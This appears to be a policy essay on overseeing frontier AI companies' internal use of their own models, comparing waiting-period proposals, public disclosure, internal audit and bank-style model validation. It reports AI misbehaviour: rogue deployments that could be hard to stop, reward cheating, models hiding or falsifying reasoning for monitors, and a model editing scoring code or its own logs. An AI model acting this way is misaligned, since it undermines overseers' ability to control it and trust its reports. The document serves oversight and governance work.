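Researchers who write about internal AI use usually compare it with more dangerous things than spreadsheets. In its essay on risks before release, METR suggests choosing a comparison based on who bears the risk. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys mainly protect the product's users, so testing before release makes sense. Pathogens and nuclear technology can harm people who never use them, so safety measures have to begin much earlier.

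Stix and colleagues reviewed seven industries and described US rules for three of them in detail. Before a laboratory can possess certain dangerous pathogens, such as the Ebola virus, it must register with the Department of Health and Human Services and submit plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. A company that wants to test a new pesticide before selling it needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency, which considers earlier results on toxicity and harm to the environment.

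The rules for new chemicals depend partly on scale. A company doing research on small quantities must assess the health risks and warn everyone who may come into contact with the substance. If it wants to test the chemical with a few customers, it must first persuade the agency that the trial is safe. It must also state the maximum amount it will make and the maximum number of people who will receive the chemical or be exposed to it. A similar rule for AI could limit how many agents a company runs, or how many systems they can reach.

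These rules also have vague boundaries. A "small" research quantity is one "not greater than reasonably necessary" for the research, which is hardly clearer than "extensively" in California's law.

Stix and colleagues reviewed only industries where accidents could be severe, spread far and fast, and be hard to put right, and where the government already regulated use before sale. Because of this selection, their examples show that regulators can oversee a dangerous product before anyone sells it, but not how often they do. Stix and colleagues also assume that an AI accident would be more like an escaped virus than a spreadsheet error, which is part of what sceptics dispute.

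Kwon and Casper's comparison with drug trials addresses a different problem, how to test something whose risks nobody yet knows. Regulators see the drug company's plans, and they also see its results while the trial is under way. But unlike volunteers in a drug trial, Hugging Face never agreed to be part of OpenAI's test. Nuclear plants, with their resident inspectors, are a better model for continuous oversight, but engineers understand how reactors fail much better than anyone understands how a frontier model might fail.

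*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* contrasts a pathogen laboratory with a carmaker testing a prototype on its own campus. The car can't hit a pedestrian in the street outside, however badly it performs, but a pathogen can leak out of the building. The essay adds that AI companies face a danger that laboratories don't, because they use their models to write some of the code that keeps those models contained.

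One reader of the essay thought test aircraft were a better comparison than pathogens. Engineers can test the parts on the ground, but eventually they have to fly the whole plane, and then it can damage whatever is below. Similarly, sandbox tests are limited when a model's real work will involve live systems. The essay's author replied that the pathogen comparison was meant to convey a breach that nobody could repair. That is a fair defence, since an escaped pathogen, unlike a crashed plane, can make copies of itself.

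All these comparisons convey how bad an accident could be better than the spreadsheet one does. But they make it easy to forget that a model can do harm without escaping. An agent's mistake in scoring a safety test, for example, is much more like a spreadsheet error than a laboratory leak.

### What can an analogy establish?

An analogy can help an auditor decide which failures to look for. Knight Capital's ignored emails, for example, are a reason to ask who reads an AI company's alerts and whether they can stop the work. Without the comparison, an auditor might examine the model but not the people around it.

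The comparison with spreadsheets can't show how likely a similar failure is in internal AI deployment. To estimate that, researchers would need a count of internal deployments as well as of failures, and nobody outside the companies has one. Panko found errors in 94% of audited spreadsheets, but that figure can't be used to estimate the share of AI models with a dangerous flaw.

Even a close match between the two cases may be only moderate evidence. Suppose that in any year 80% of badly governed companies miss an important warning, but so do 40% of well-governed ones. Someone who began by thinking a company was equally likely to be either kind, and then learned that it had missed a warning, should put the chance that it is badly governed at

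0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4),

or about 67%. The true percentages could be very different, and the famous spreadsheet failures can't supply them, because well-run organisations may have missed just as many warnings and been lucky.

Direct study of AI companies is better evidence than the spreadsheet comparison of whether internal use is dangerous enough to justify stricter checks. In its pilot, METR tested the companies' best internal models and could read their unedited reasoning. It concluded that in February and March 2026 agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have withstood a determined effort to shut them down. It expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months.

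## Should a model meet the same standard inside a company as outside?

If rogue agents will soon be harder to stop, a company could wait to use each new model for AI research until people have had time to examine it. Jacob Brinton, Dario Amodei and Dwarkesh Patel each proposed such a rule between 24 November and 2 December 2026. They disagree mainly about whether the company must also release the model to the public.

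### Three rules for a new model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined five principles for a US law on frontier AI. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to the details quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could then make the waiting period much longer.

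Amodei wants to prevent a process in which each AI model builds the next without anyone understanding how. AI can't do this yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon. He doesn't object to routine uses of AI in AI research, such as writing code to filter data, which companies have had models do for years.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, podcast host Patel (2026) supports the waiting period but would also bar a developer from using a model to build its successor until the public has had the model for at least 90 days. The developer could take as long as it needed to prepare safeguards before the release. The public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up.

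*If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, Brinton's essay on the forum LessWrong, offers the simplest rule. Companies could use a model in their internal research as soon as it is publicly released, but not before.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March. The table gives the first day the company could use it to improve later models.

| Rule | If it releases the model on 1 May | If it never releases the model |
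|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own 14-day wait | 15 March | 15 March |
| Amodei's proposed law | 30 April to 30 May | 30 April to 30 May |
| Brinton's rule | 1 May | Never |
| Patel's rule | 30 July | Never |

Anthropic voluntarily adopted the 14-day wait "as an experiment", according to Amodei's essay, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The wait is much shorter than the period Amodei recommends for everyone. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

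A waiting period creates something like a release gate, because it gives people a set time to object before the model starts its most sensitive work. But it doesn't require anyone to examine the model during that time. Amodei's other principles would help. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and the government could block internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

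Anthropic seems to have made good use of another recent delay. It put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved staff to security work. They found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but staff had evidently not found time to fix them before.

### How much time would the rules buy?

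Using a model of AI progress, Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The estimates also assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

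If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. By the same method, the six-week delay to training would gain only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The gain is small because the company's other research continues during the training delay, whereas a waiting period holds up research each time a better model could be used for it.

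Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the 14-day wait almost absurdly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. The waits would total 84 days, which is little time to solve problems that researchers have worked on for years. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but values Anthropic's experiment as practice. A company that has tried a short wait will at least know whether it can keep a model out of its research systems.

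### Too dangerous for the public, but safe enough for research?

Patel argues that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public should not use it to build the model's successor. He compares doing so to leaving a dangerous dog at home with a baby because it might bite somebody in the park. He worries that a misaligned model would corrupt its more capable successor. In his view, a company has to solve every problem of public release anyway before it can trust a model with this work. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, restates the argument as a claim that a company should take the smaller risk before the larger one.

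The main reply is that public release brings risks of misuse that internal use mostly avoids. Anthropic unveiled Mythos but declined to release it because the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Even a perfectly obedient model with that ability could be dangerous in the hands of criminals.

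Suppose a model has 100 million users, one in a million of them tries to get its help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards fail in 1% of these attempts. There will be 100 attempts and, on average, one success. If 3,000 employees were just as likely to try and the safeguards never worked, the expected number of successes would be 0.003, so internal use would still be about 300 times safer in this respect.

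That calculation applies only to danger from users. The danger from a model that deceives its developers depends on what the model can access, and it can usually access more inside the company than outside.

In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Some people at the companies and elsewhere had discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and others had discussed whether to train new ones at all. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions.

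Most of the technical problems in the report concern control rather than misuse. Sources told Mills that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They said training had made models better at getting rewards by cheating, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the monitors. Keeping such a model inside the company would solve none of these problems. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed with the general point, telling Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. OpenAI's spokesperson answered less directly, pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The two dozen sources were anonymous, and they are too few to show how widely the staff share these fears.

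Patel also argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to catch agents that are sabotaging its successor. This goes too far. A public monitor has to spot a disguised request among millions of conversations, and the people writing these requests can keep trying new wordings. Inside the company, staff can limit an agent to a few systems and read every change it makes to the most sensitive code, so they might be able to control a model that they couldn't safely release. But people know much less about how a model might sabotage training than about how someone might ask for a weapon.

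What a company may do with a model it withholds should therefore depend on why it is withholding it. If the company is worried only that criminals would misuse the model, closely supervised internal research can be reasonable. If its own staff can't tell whether the model is deceiving them, they should above all avoid using it to build the next model.

A safe release doesn't show that a model is fit for AI research either, because customers never give it access to the company's training code. Patel's rule could also encourage companies to release models too early. It wouldn't require a release, but a company in a close race would want to start its 90 days as soon as possible and might cut short its work on safeguards. The government would then need the power to block releases as well.

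### What would competitors and the public learn?

Patel, like Stix and colleagues, expects companies to release less as AI research speeds up. To release a model, a company has to build filters and interfaces, make arrangements with cloud providers and consult its lawyers. It also has to train the model in skills like designing slides, which don't help with AI research. If new models start to replace office workers, each release could also provoke the public or the government.

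Under Patel's or Brinton's rule, a company could not avoid this work by keeping its best models private. Competitors could use and study each model before its developer used it to get further ahead, which Patel hopes would prevent a dangerous concentration of power in one company. Brinton thinks the delay between internal use and release intensifies the race unnecessarily. This is plausible if companies assume the worst about rivals' unreleased models. But an impressive release can also make rivals hurry, and none of these essays offers data on which effect is larger.

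A voluntary rule burdens only the companies that follow it. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never slow down. Anthropic has since delayed training, held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones, so he was too pessimistic about at least one company. But his point about rivals is a good argument for a law that binds every company.

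A US law would not bind companies in China. Brinton believes his rule would leave the US in the lead, and Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

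The public would learn more from a release than from a company's own tests, partly because customers would use the model far more than the company tests it. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in a million tasks. A company that tries 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while ten million customer tasks would produce about ten cases. Somebody would still have to recognise and report them, and 90 days might not be long enough.

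### Could companies disclose more without releasing the model?

Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish regular reports on the models they use internally, whether or not they release them. The reports would cover four subjects:

- **Capabilities:** how well the models do on tests of AI research, and how they differ from public ones.
- **Usage:** which tasks they do, and how long they work without human direction.
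- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to fool its own monitors.
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses are forbidden, and how staff report problems.

If a company won't disclose all of this, Charnock and colleagues would start by asking which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it plans to respond, how far its internal models have moved ahead in areas such as hacking, what safeguards they have, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly.

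Specific answers would let outsiders judge whether a check is adequate. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use. Readers who know this can ask what testers could find in a day, but they couldn't if the company had mentioned only a "review".

Reports would make failures more visible to outsiders but would not prevent them, and outsiders can't easily check what the company writes. Charnock and colleagues seem optimistic in thinking that companies have little incentive to mislead because a false statement would be on record if something later went wrong. Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled its research speed matched the company's central estimate but still gave readers the wrong impression. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge a worse possibility, that a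 company might avoid looking closely at its own practices so that it has nothing embarrassing to disclose.

### Internal auditors who report to the board

A company could also check itself more independently. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a permanent team that examines how well the company manages risk and reports to the board of directors instead of the managers whose work it examines. Many companies, especially in finance, already divide risk management among three groups. The people who make the product are responsible for its risks, specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs.

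At an AI company, an auditor might pick 50 warnings from the system that monitors agents and find out who read each one, how quickly, and what they did. She could do this without knowing whether the model had bad intentions. If nobody had opened 20 of the warnings, the board would learn that the company's main defence was weaker than its managers believed. Schuett adds that internal auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers.

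*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of a model itself, of the systems around it, and of the company's decision-making. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of access controls and monitoring stay useful for longer, and ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills they require. The paper puts the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly audit of any kind could miss three models in a row.

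Internal audit would reduce the problem of builders checking their own work if the auditors are independent in practice. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture auditors, and that auditors may lack the skill to recognise bad practice. He cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but that may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. JPMorgan had internal auditors in 2012, and the OCC later ordered the bank to improve their work too.

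### A new model asks to change the training code

Bank-style inventories and independent validation would be more specific than a waiting period, because they apply to a particular use of a model. Suppose an AI company's new model can read the company's training pipeline, the series of programs that prepare data, train the next model and score the results. The engineers now want to let the model change these programs too. Under bank-style rules, this would be a new use that needs a new review, even though the model is the same.

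The team first updates the inventory entry, which lists the model's version, owner and purpose, and every system the model can read or change. The company ranks the new use as critical because a fault in the pipeline could affect every later model.

An independent validator then tests the model on a copy of the pipeline. She gives the model 300 realistic jobs, some of which offer a shortcut, such as raising a test score by editing the program that calculates it. She also plants faults in other changes to see whether the company's monitors and reviewers catch them.

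If the model completes all 300 jobs without a serious fault, she can be fairly confident that its true fault rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of doing so. But a model with a rate just under 1% would still introduce nearly ten serious faults a week if it made 1,000 changes a week. The result is also much weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested.

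The validator therefore approves write access with conditions. The model may change the code that loads data, but a person must approve any change to the code that scores or rewards the next model. The model can't edit its own logs or monitors, and engineers save a copy of the pipeline before each change so they can undo it. Permission ends after 30 days, or as soon as the company retrains the model or gives it new tools.

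JPMorgan's reviewers also approved a model on a condition that nobody enforced. An AI company could enforce many of its conditions with software. The model would get a password for the pipeline only after the validator signed, and the password would expire with the permission. If the head of training could overrule the validator, the board should at least hear about it each time.

This procedure would deal with four of the five conditions that keep scrutiny low by adding a gate, a separate checker and a list of uses, and by narrowing the model's access. Outsiders would still see nothing unless the company published the results or a regulator could inspect them. The review might take a week or two, compared with 60 days or more under Amodei's proposal. A waiting period delays every model equally, whether or not it is dangerous, and then allows its use.

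### Secrecy, cost, enforcement and false assurance

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Figures on computing power, for example, could reveal plans for a new model or push rivals to spend more. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Gomez and colleagues suggest letting auditors read the most sensitive material only in a secure room or for a limited time. These arrangements can protect secrets without weakening oversight, as long as the company doesn't decide which records a regulator may see.

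Reporting should take less work after the first report, since Charnock and colleagues expect most of the effort to go into building the inventory. Validation would take continuing work, because the company would have to repeat it for each important new use. It would also take time from the few people who understand frontier models. The company could limit this by reviewing only uses that could affect later models or outside systems, which would exclude an agent that drafts press releases.

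Enforcement is a bigger problem for the waiting period. Ten updates of 3% each would make a model 34% better, and a company could argue that none of them was a "significantly greater" improvement. An inspector would also have to work out whether an engineer had used the model to fix a product or to improve the next model. Brinton's rule is easier to check, because an inspector could compare the models in use with those on sale. Even then, a company might release a weakened version and use a stronger one internally. Evaluators with access to the company's logs could catch some of this, which is a good reason to adopt that part of Amodei's plan first.

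None of the three rules would clearly have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability and the rules restrict only research and development. Limits on what a model can reach during a test, as in the pipeline example, would have been more useful.

An audit could also make people feel safer than they are. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could show to be true or false. An auditor can still check whether staff read warnings, or whether a model has access that nobody approved. The auditor should state that these checks reveal little about the model's aims, and the company should not advertise them as proof that the model is safe.

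The law could also stop companies from using a successful audit as a legal defense. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability if it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, but both think liability is not enough without regulation.
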